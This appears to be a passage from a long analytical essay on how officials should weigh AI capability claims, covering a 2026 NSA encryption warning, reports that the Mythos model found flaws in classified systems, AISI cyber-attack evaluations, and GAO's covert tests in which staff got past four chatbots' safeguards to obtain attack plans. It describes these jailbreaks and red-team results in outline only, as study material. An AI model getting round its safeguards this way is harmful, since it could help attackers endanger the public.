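At another briefing that week, committee members saw a demonstration of jailbroken models, including ways to use them to plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger afterwards called it "very scary". His colleague Andy Ogles was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf". That availability was a reason for alarm, but it also meant that withholding one new model would do little to reduce the danger.

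### The encryption warning of December 2026

Most secure internet connections rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and check each other's digital signatures. Its two common families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that take too much computation to solve with any publicly known method, though a large quantum computer could solve them. Governments have therefore been planning for years to replace both with post-quantum cryptography, which depends on different problems.

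*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, by the Axios journalist Jim VandeHei (2026), reports that AI companies first raised their concerns in private, in conversations that had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

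VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three had. Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two people said Anthropic had paused in October. If that is right, the NSA warned the people who relied on the cryptography well over a month after it had judged the work sensitive enough to stop.

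The public warning came on Wednesday 2 December. The NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and suppliers of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks, that the companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, were "a significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, ONCD, NSA and CISA played down the immediate danger.

Both assessments could be right. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, as the NSA pointed out, and some equipment has built-in cryptography that is hard to update. A weakness that no one can yet exploit is already urgent for the owners of such systems, but matters much less to someone making a purchase online.

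Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move to post-quantum cryptography that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

British cybersecurity officials confirmed on 3 December that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in use, though they too saw "no immediate threat", according to an article in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

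That evening NIST (2026), the US institute that sets civilian cryptography standards, announced that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The security expert Christopher Soghoian noted in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the announcement referred to research Anthropic had reported. He took this to mean a different finding from the one the agencies had warned about, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. That finding was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged it no threat to anything in use. So within three days the public heard about a published weakness in the new cryptography and a secret weakness in existing cryptography, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies' warning referred to the published one.

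Anthropic and OpenAI cleared up some of this in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December. They said that each had made its discoveries while testing unreleased models, but they named no algorithm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes them as saying that the post-quantum standards "do not share the same weaknesses". The companies also stressed that the flaws "have always existed", a phrase Constantin (2026) used in the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This is true of any mathematical flaw, and it presents the companies as having discovered the problem. But if nobody else knew about the flaws, the discovery still changed the risk.

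### Guessing the algorithm from the NSA's list

Officials would not name the weak algorithm, so experts tried to work out which it was. According to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), the technical advisory that the NSA published with its warning listed six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use. The advisory told operators to check particularly for algorithms missing from the agency's approved lists. Its examples, quoted in Garrett (2026), *What do we do with keys?*, included elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521". The numbers are the curve sizes in bits, and much of the internet uses 256-bit curves.

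Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thought the advisory's message was clear. In Valsorda (2026), *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, he concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while P-384 and RSA might be adequate for now. The security specialist Ryan Hurst was less sure. In Hurst (2026), *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, he wrote that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect the advisory to include them with or without a new attack.

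Hurst's objection is about how much the list can prove. Evidence supports a theory only so far as it is more likely to appear if the theory is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader starts with a 25% suspicion that someone has weakened 256-bit curves. The reader thinks the NSA would certainly print this list if so, and would be 90% likely to print it anyway. The odds then change from 1:3 to

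(1 ÷ 3) × (1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.37,

which is a probability of about 27%. The list has barely moved the reader. Valsorda's reading would be much stronger if the NSA had departed from its usual recommendations.

Other clues came from people who had, or might have had, inside information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him the 256-bit curve P-256 was broken. That seems to corroborate Valsorda, but Schneier added it to a post dated the day after Valsorda's, and his source might have been repeating the same inference. Cryptographers can also call an algorithm "broken" once an attack beats its intended strength, even if nobody could afford to carry out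 the attack.

The objection that vague warnings breed rumour is therefore serious. Valsorda's guess, if correct, gave hostile researchers the clue that secrecy was supposed to deny them, and if wrong, may have led some defenders to start by replacing the wrong thing. But silence from officials would not have prevented speculation. Caputo and colleagues report that it had peaked the week before, with rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption. The agencies could have said on Wednesday that the new standards did not share the weaknesses, as the companies did on Saturday. That would have answered one of the most practical questions without naming the weak algorithm.

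### How the two warnings compare

| Question | April: Mythos Preview | December: encryption |
|---|---|---|
| How many independent sources were there? | One company, testing its own model | Two companies with separate discoveries |
| Did the companies confirm a finding against their own interest? | Partly: Anthropic gave up a general release | Partly: both restricted their own products |
| Did anyone say what was not affected? | Anthropic reported flaws in every operating system and browser | Yes: the post-quantum standards |
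| Was the advice sound even if the claim was wrong? | Repairing software flaws is useful anyway, but few had the model | Mostly: the move was already planned |
| What did it cost others? | Organisations without access lacked a tool that others had | Hurried upgrades and, at least in part, a fall in bitcoin |

The December warning had better support, though not as much as the number of supporters suggests. The British officials confirmed that a discovery existed but did not make a second one. The eight companies endorsed the move to new cryptography, which they could have done without seeing the finding. The two discoverers did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, each result is strong evidence for the other, but otherwise each depends on one company and whoever checked its work.

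In April the only evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI's decision to release its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers shows that a rival was also worried about what such models could do, but it is not evidence about Mythos.

Both warnings also served as advertising, since a company promotes its model by calling it too dangerous to release or by reporting that it found flaws human cryptographers had missed. The companies' actions are more informative, because companies have less reason to take such steps for a claim they do not believe. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview. In December, both companies limited their customers' ability to look for cryptographic weaknesses and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography. If Reuters' sources are right, they had also stopped valuable research.

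The harm to others was easiest to see in the markets. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and a US official told Caputo and colleagues that "Bank accounts are not being drained." Geo News attributes bitcoin's fall to the announcement, but the earlier rumours may have contributed. Some of the fall may also have been justified if the secret weakness affects the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for its signatures. The announcement's vagueness most clearly harmed people whose systems were never at risk, because they had no way of knowing they were safe.

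### Can useful advice make up for missing proof?

Hurst argued that people could know what to do without settling which algorithm was weak. Even the experts who urged calm in Geller's article advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

There is a good case for this because the advice did not depend on the secret evidence. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an order President Trump signed in June, already required agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum methods, by the end of 2030 for key establishment and by the end of 2031 for digital signatures. National Security Systems were exempt from those dates but faced a separate NSA deadline on 1 January, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Following the December advice would therefore have been worthwhile for an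 operator even if the AI finding later proved mistaken.

But the finding was needed to justify the hurry. Imagine a firm that plans to replace its cryptography over four years for $10 million because of quantum computers. Doing it in one year would cost $14 million, so only the extra $4 million depends on the secret claim. If an attack during the three years saved would cost the firm $50 million, hurrying pays once the chance of such an attack exceeds

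$4 million ÷ $50 million = 8%.

A firm with only $5 million at stake would need the chance to be above 80%. Good advice lowered the amount of proof the first firm needed, but lowered it much less for the second. Neither firm could estimate the chance from the NSA's press release.

Rushed changes can also take down important systems. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K effort, but without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing software around the world before the year 2000. An organisation that suffers an outage may never have faced the attack it was trying to prevent.

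The new cryptography might also be weaker than people expect. Anthropic said its published lattice result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which the main new standards rely on. The NSA partly allowed for this by telling operators to make sure their systems could change algorithms again. That recommendation is useful whichever algorithm fails next, and is probably the best example in either episode of advice that needs no secret evidence.

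The Five Eyes intelligence partners gave businesses much less to act on in June. They warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away and told boards to make sure their defences worked under pressure, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The advice is sensible but would have applied in any year.

### Private requests behind the public warning

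AI companies faced something closer to a restriction than the purely advisory warning the public saw in December. Besides the requested pause in cryptography research, VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The administration, he writes, "has rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. He does not name the models or say what would have happened if a company had refused.

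The NSA has since proposed further measures, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies might have to limit what customers can do, and the agency might see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule could shut out many of the foreign experts at American AI companies. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

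OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how companies handle such findings because of its strong interest in encryption. But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

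A warning can be useful even if the alarm was false, because an operator who upgrades early still has better cryptography. A laboratory that stops work over a false alarm has only lost time, so to justify a pause, officials need evidence that the pause itself reduces harm. That depends on how soon someone outside their reach could make the same discovery. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math", and the joint statement partly supports him. Two companies working separately both found weaknesses, which makes the warning more credible but also makes it more likely that a foreign laboratory will find them too.

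## How much does a private briefing prove about an AI system?

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department issued its order, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Ten days later, a journalist who had quoted the remark warned readers not to take it literally. An unnamed US official gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

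Both men were well placed to know, because Rudd runs the agency that defends the government's most sensitive networks and Warner's committee hears classified evidence. But the public received only one sentence from a private conversation, and people changed its meaning as they repeated it.

### How the remark changed in the retelling

Nobody has published Rudd's own words. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes a private briefing. Rudd may well have explained there which systems the testers attacked and what access they started with, but Warner gave neither detail when he spoke in public. The longest version of Warner's remark is in a blog post, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*. In it, Warner says "thank God it was Anthropic" and uses the break-ins to argue for compulsory rather than voluntary testing, because the next company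 might have a less ethical chief executive. He does not mention that the break-ins happened during an authorised exercise.

A few days later, The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* accurately quoted Warner to illustrate how powerful AI had become. It made clear that he was passing on what Rudd had told him, but didn't mention the exercise or that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing.

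About a week after that, social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The NSA had not confirmed anything. On 21 June, the headline of Mishra (2026), *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, also dropped the word "almost" and changed "our" classified systems, which could mean those of the whole government, to the NSA's.

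Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, posted a correction the same day. He thought it "would be a mistake to read that literally" and inferred that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Straight Arrow also quotes him as saying he should have added caveats. People trying to calm the story down then added unsupported details. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* reported Joshi's inference about other tools and special conditions as fact. Virtual Uncle went further and described replicas of the classified networks, which neither Warner nor Joshi had mentioned.

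The official who spoke to the Associated Press added two missing qualifications: Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the exercise together through Project Glasswing, and finding a flaw is different from breaking in. The official did not deny that Mythos had broken in, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same work. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Online commenters also quoted an update, apparently from Joshi, in which a US official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the update, Rudd did speak of hours rather than weeks but was describing a test of internal security.

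Even the model's identity is uncertain. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names Mythos Preview, while Straight Arrow refers to Anthropic's latest model, which by then was Mythos 5. Mythos Preview seems more likely, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke. But the agencies could have had early access to Mythos 5.

Tom's Hardware dated the exercise to 11 June, the date of Warner's remark, and suggested that the exercise explained the next day's order. None of the officials who defended the order to reporters gave the exercise as a reason. They talked about a jailbreak, which matters only to people who have to get past safeguards.

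Mythos quickly found flaws in networks whose owners have every reason to protect them. That is still worrying, even though it doesn't follow that a stranger with an internet connection could have entered those networks.

### What a capability claim has to state

A capability claim is useful to somebody who was not in the room only if it comes with its conditions. Seven of them matter most:

1. The exact version of the model, because developers update models without changing their names.
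2. Whether the safeguards were on. With them off, a test measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what an ordinary customer could get from it.
3. The tools, access and human help that the model had.
4. The target and its defences.
5. The number of attempts, including the failures.
6. The success rate, with a definition of success that the testers chose beforehand.
7. The result of a comparison test, using other models or skilled people without AI.

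Warner's sentence contains part of the fourth item and a rough version of the sixth. "Almost all" is a proportion of an unstated total, which could be every classified system in the government or a dozen that the testers selected. "Broke into" could mean that Mythos took control of a system, read one file, or found a flaw that an expert then exploited.

The missing comparison with human testers and other models matters just as much. If the testers began inside the network, and the systems there ran old software, a competent human team with ordinary tools might also have succeeded in hours, and the result would reflect the networks' weaknesses more than Mythos's abilities. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many of them regularly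 used other models for security audits and training, which is relevant experience but can't establish how those models would have done on classified networks.

Officials could state most of the seven conditions without helping an attacker. The target is the main exception, but they could still say whether it was a working system or a copy, and whether anyone was defending it.

### The UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview

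The UK's AISI published results for the same family of models in a form that outsiders can assess. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, one of which is "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

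The second kind is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

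AISI gave the number of attempts, so readers can calculate how uncertain the result is. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. It can sometimes carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show whether it would usually succeed.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AISI post quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The interval for that result runs from about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier version's, so chance could account for some of the improvement. Chance is a less likely explanation for the newer version's result on "Cooling Tower", a simulation of a network that runs industrial equipment. It solved the simulation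 in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never completed it. Because both versions had the same name, a statement in June that "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have been correct only for the earlier one.

AISI also disclosed the limits of its tests. Its researchers told the model to attack and gave it access to a network that nobody was defending, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The post does not state which safeguards were on, which is one of the seven conditions.

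Warner's remark would fit AISI's results fairly well if it means that Rudd's testers put Mythos inside the networks and directed it, and it found serious flaws within hours. The remark is harder to believe if it means that Mythos broke in from outside, unaided and through active defences, because that would go far beyond AISI's results.

Other researchers can also dispute published results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by an AI research organisation, notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The benchmark results count against the idea that no other model was as capable as Mythos Preview. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about capability, because whether one happens also depends on who wants to cause it. However,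 Shah reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests.

Such evidence became harder to produce in June. The order barred AISI from using the newest Mythos model, and The Economist reported that the administration had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing reports.

### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tested safeguards rather than raw ability. In spring 2026, its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without the companies' knowledge, and tried to obtain plans for attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, describes two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and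 Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the scenarios after talking to experts and randomly assigned each platform to one.

All four platforms produced detailed plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the testers got round them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. To avoid helping attackers, it did not publish its prompts or the plans, and it labelled the platforms A to D.

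One success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, so GAO established its main point. It did not establish how often safeguards fail, because it tested each platform only once. The failure rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or tests. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 prompts. The company's representatives said that a third had drawn harmless answers, a third had drawn refusals, and others had led the model to redirect the user towards something less harmful. The safeguards usually worked on individual prompts but failed in all four tests. The count by test matters more if an attacker can keep trying, while the count by prompt would matter more if the company reliably banned people after a few refusals.

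GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled in hours what GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. The case for added harm depends heavily on that estimate, yet GAO's summary describes no control group that tried the same task with a search engine and no AI. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. That objection is fair, because one scenario per platform isn't enough to tell a weak safeguard from an easy task, but it doesn't affect the finding that GAO got past all four sets of safeguards.

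People also dropped qualifications when describing this study. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, said a terrorist could log on and have a concrete plan in less than 12 hours, although GAO had cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. FedScoop described both grid plans as drone attacks, but GAO listed one using a drone and one using firearms. Anyone can catch these slips by reading GAO's summary, but as the table shows, nobody outside the government can check Warner's remark this way.

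| Condition | Rudd's briefing, as known publicly | AISI's first test on The Last Ones | GAO's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Mythos"; outlets disagree on which | The first tested version of Mythos Preview | Four named platforms, with anonymous results |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | On, and GAO bypassed them |
| Tools and help | Unknown | Instructions to attack, and network access | Prompts written by GAO staff |
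| Target | Sensitive government systems | A simulated company network with no defenders | Plans for two kinds of attack |
| Attempts | Unknown | 10 | One test per platform |
| Success | "Almost all" systems (Warner); flaws found (the official) | 3 complete attacks; 22 of 32 steps on average | All four |
| Comparison | None known | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps | An estimate of "weeks or months" without AI |

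### A proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The seven conditions describe a test, but an official can't use them to judge how bad a result is. Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks on 30 June, based on four criteria. Capability gain is how much more a user can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and repetition somebody needs to turn the technique into an attack. Discoverability is how easily others could obtain it.

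The scale lets the two sides of the June dispute state their disagreement more precisely. Anthropic's comparison tests, if sound, imply a very low score for capability gain, while David Sacks's claim that the bypass let people operate a cyberweapon implies a high one. There is little evidence about breadth, because a report of one technique covers only the tasks its authors tried. Amazon's researchers found the method within about two days of the public release, which may mean that it was easy to discover or that the researchers were very good.

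Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and called it "a work in progress". It invited other developers to join and promised more details soon. The draft it published on 30 June had no numerical thresholds, no rule for combining the four scores and no worked cases. In August, Warner and four other senators were still asking the administration how it would tell isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that create unacceptable risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They evidently did not think the industry's draft had answered that question for the government.

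The lack of a rule for combining the scores is a serious problem. In an invented example where each criterion runs from 1 to 5, a universal jailbreak that only a skilled state agency could find and use might score 5, 5, 1 and 1. A well-known trick that unlocks one harmless answer might score 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both get 12 if the scores are added and 25 if they are multiplied. Yet if the worry is foreign military intelligence, as it was in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, the universal jailbreak is far worse.

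Two of the scores can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Capability gain falls whenever someone releases a strong rival model. Discoverability rises when someone publishes the technique, so a leak alone can move a secret jailbreak up the scale. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

Anthropic scores a jailbreak high on capability gain if it speeds up even experts. That makes sense for hacking, but it might understate how much a jailbreak helps beginners. GAO's testers obtained information that already existed, and GAO worried about how quickly a user could assemble it. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Actual use is not among the four criteria, so assessors would need a further test to apply that example.

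The developers drafting the scale also have an interest in making their own failures look minor. Amazon, which found the jailbreak that started the June dispute, is an investor in Anthropic. Rivals on the same committee may restrain one another, but they all benefit from a scale that rarely justifies taking a product off the market. Outside assessors could reduce this problem by scoring the same jailbreaks separately and publishing how often they agree.

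### Likelihood, confidence and lost caveats

Intelligence agencies have long had to summarize uncertain evidence briefly for busy people. In the United States, the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate what they know from what they assume, and use likelihood words consistently. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

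The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that heads has a 50% chance. Someone who has heard one rumour about a break-in might think it likely but have low confidence in that estimate. To avoid confusing readers, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

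If Rudd's analysts had written up the exercise for publication, they might have written something like this invented statement: "Mythos would very likely find serious flaws in similar networks within a day. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on one exercise in which the testers already had access." This is only a little longer than Warner's sentence. But the directive governs intelligence analysis, so it did not bind a senator speaking at a hearing.

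Such rules exist partly because of what happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him and passed on the results, and US agencies circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. American officers could not question him about his claims before the war. In 2005 the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up to examine the failure, concluded that he had made the story up and that virtually all American intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from him.

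A reader of those reports could easily have mistaken their number for corroboration. The commission found the same problem in the president's daily intelligence briefs, whose headlines and constant repetition gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

Britain's Butler Review of 2004, which examined the government's use of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that the public dossier of September 2002 had left out warnings about how thin some of the evidence was. The dossier also said that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that officials took this to mean short-range battlefield munitions. A member of the public could just as well have imagined missiles. The phrase "classified systems" can likewise be read in more than one way.

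Warner's case differs from Curveball's in important ways. Nobody has suggested that Rudd invented the exercise, and the Associated Press found an official who confirmed that it took place. AI testers also have an advantage over analysts with a single defector, because they can usually repeat the test. If the agencies kept the model version, the instructions and a copy of the target, a second team could run the exercise again and compare the results.

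### How far a briefing should move an official

Bayes' rule, used to test Valsorda's guess about the NSA's list, also applies to briefings. It multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The claim is that a jailbreak gives attackers an ability they could not get from any other available tool. Before hearing anything, an official gives this a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. A colleague then gives a worrying briefing. The official thinks there would be an 80% chance of such a briefing if the claim were true, and a 40% chance if it were false, since honest people report false alarms too. The briefing is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true:

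(1 ÷ 9) × 2 = 2 ÷ 9, or a probability of about 18%.

Next comes a comparison test, in which several weaker models do the same thing as the jailbroken one. The official would expect that result 80% of the time if the claim were false, but only 4% of the time if it were true. It is twenty times likelier if the claim is false:

(2 ÷ 9) ÷ 20 = 1 ÷ 90, or a probability of about 1%.

The comparison outweighs the briefing because it is much better at distinguishing a true claim from a false one. An accurate report that a safeguard failed is weak evidence about whether the failure matters, so the official can give the briefing less weight without thinking that the colleague lied or was careless.

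The final figure depends on the inputs. If the company that made the model ran the comparison, the official might treat the result as only four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The probability would then fall from 18% to about 5%. An official who began at 50% would rise to 67% after the briefing, then fall to 9% after the original comparison. In each case, the comparison changes the estimate more than the briefing did.

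A briefing can also deserve more weight than this one. If the colleague brought logs of ten attempts made with the safeguards on, and a comparison in which every other model failed, that evidence might be twenty times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A starting probability of 10% would then rise to 69%. Rank and sincerity can't replace those details, because a sincere general may be passing on a summary that somebody else shortened.

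Suppose a second official gives the same warning. Doubling the odds again would raise the probability from 18% to 31%, but this is right only if the second official learned about the danger independently. If the second official is repeating the first, the second briefing was just as likely whether the claim was true or false, so its multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 18%. Counting ten retellings of one briefing as new evidence would raise the probability from 10% to 99%, even though no one had run another test.

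Most of the articles about Warner's remark count as a single source because they go back to one senator's account of one general's words. The official who spoke to the Associated Press adds some evidence by describing features of the exercise that Warner left out. The official in Joshi's apparent update might add a little more, or might be the same person. All of these accounts seem to describe the same exercise, so their agreement makes it more likely that the exercise took place but does little to show that Mythos would do as well against another network or that a different model would have done worse.

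Partly independent sources add some evidence, but less than fully independent ones would. A second analyst who reads the original logs can check whether the first misread them, but a flaw in the test itself would mislead both. An official who hears the same warning from the NSA, CAISI and a company should therefore ask each whose test it is relying on.

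## How sure should officials be before they warn or restrict?

The official in the last example, who put the chance of a danger at 18% after a worrying briefing, still has to decide what to do about it. How probable the danger must be to justify acting depends on the response. A warning that imposes little burden can be worthwhile even when the danger is probably not real. A ban on a product with millions of users needs much better evidence, and some bans would be a mistake even if the danger were certain.

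### Weighing the cost of acting against the harm

Suppose that a danger, if real, would cause an amount of harm H. A proposed step would avert a share s of that harm, and would cost C whether or not the danger turned out to be real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the step averts p × s × H on average. It is worth taking when that is more than it costs:

p × s × H > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (s × H).

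Officials should therefore act when the danger's probability exceeds the harm that acting would cause divided by the harm it would prevent. The table shows how this rule works for a potential harm of 1,000, in invented units.

| Step | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 20%, or 200 | 1% |
| Restriction | 100 | 60%, or 600 | About 17% |
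| The same restriction, when other models offer the same capability | 100 | 5%, or 50 | 200%, so no probability is enough |

The danger in the last row may be real, but the restriction does more harm than it could prevent because attackers can switch to another model. A comparison test therefore helps officials judge the restriction as well as the claim of danger. Even officials who were certain that Fable 5 was dangerous would have needed one to find out whether taking it offline would help. If Anthropic's own comparisons are sound, the June order was close to the case in the last row, at least for Amazon's technique.

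One reply is to restrict the other models too. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the administration thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should limit many more models from other laboratories. That would be more consistent, but the combined cost could still exceed the harm averted. For example, if restricting each of eight models costs 100 and restricting them all averts 600 in harm, the total cost is 800. A US order also could not have withdrawn one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, because it was Chinese.

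When officials could issue a warning instead, they need to be more confident to justify a restriction than if their only alternative were to do nothing. In the example, the restriction averts 400 more in harm than the warning if the capability is real, and it costs 98 more. It is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the capability is real exceeds 98 ÷ 400, or about 25%. At 20%, restricting is better than doing nothing but worse than warning.

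The answer also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the potential harm were 10,000, the restriction in the last row would avert 500 and need a probability of only 20%. Someone who fears a catastrophe can therefore reasonably support a measure that would do little to prevent it. Officials had some basis for a high estimate of harm in June, because Anthropic had written in its launch post that Fable 5's abilities, without safeguards, "could be misused to cause serious damage". But at a harm of one million the required probability falls to 0.2%, so an official who is free to choose the estimate can justify almost any measure.

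That figure needs as careful a defence as the probability, and setting it is partly a political judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying high-risk AI systems, makes a similar point about acceptable failure rates. It argues that engineers and companies should not set these rates alone, and that they did not do so in aviation, where experts agreed on a one-in-a-billion standard. It adds that no major jurisdiction has yet made this public decision for AI.

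The probability is usually uncertain too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each credible reading of the evidence. If the credible range runs from 5% to 40%, the warning is justified across the whole range, but the restriction is justified only near the top. Officials can then warn immediately and debate the restriction later.

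### Waiting, false alarms and officials' own interests

So far the comparison has been between acting and never acting. Often the real alternative is to act tomorrow, with better evidence. Take a 20% chance of danger and the restriction that averts 600. Ordering it now, and keeping it, has an expected value of

0.2 × 600 − 100 = 20.

Waiting a day for a test that settles the question means paying for the restriction only if the danger is real. The expected value is then

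0.2 × (600 − 100) = 100,

less the expected harm that the delay lets through. Acting at once is better only if a day's delay would let through more than 400 of the 600 units that the restriction could avert. Most tests don't settle a question completely, so the true advantage of waiting is smaller, but it can be large even for a fairly good test.

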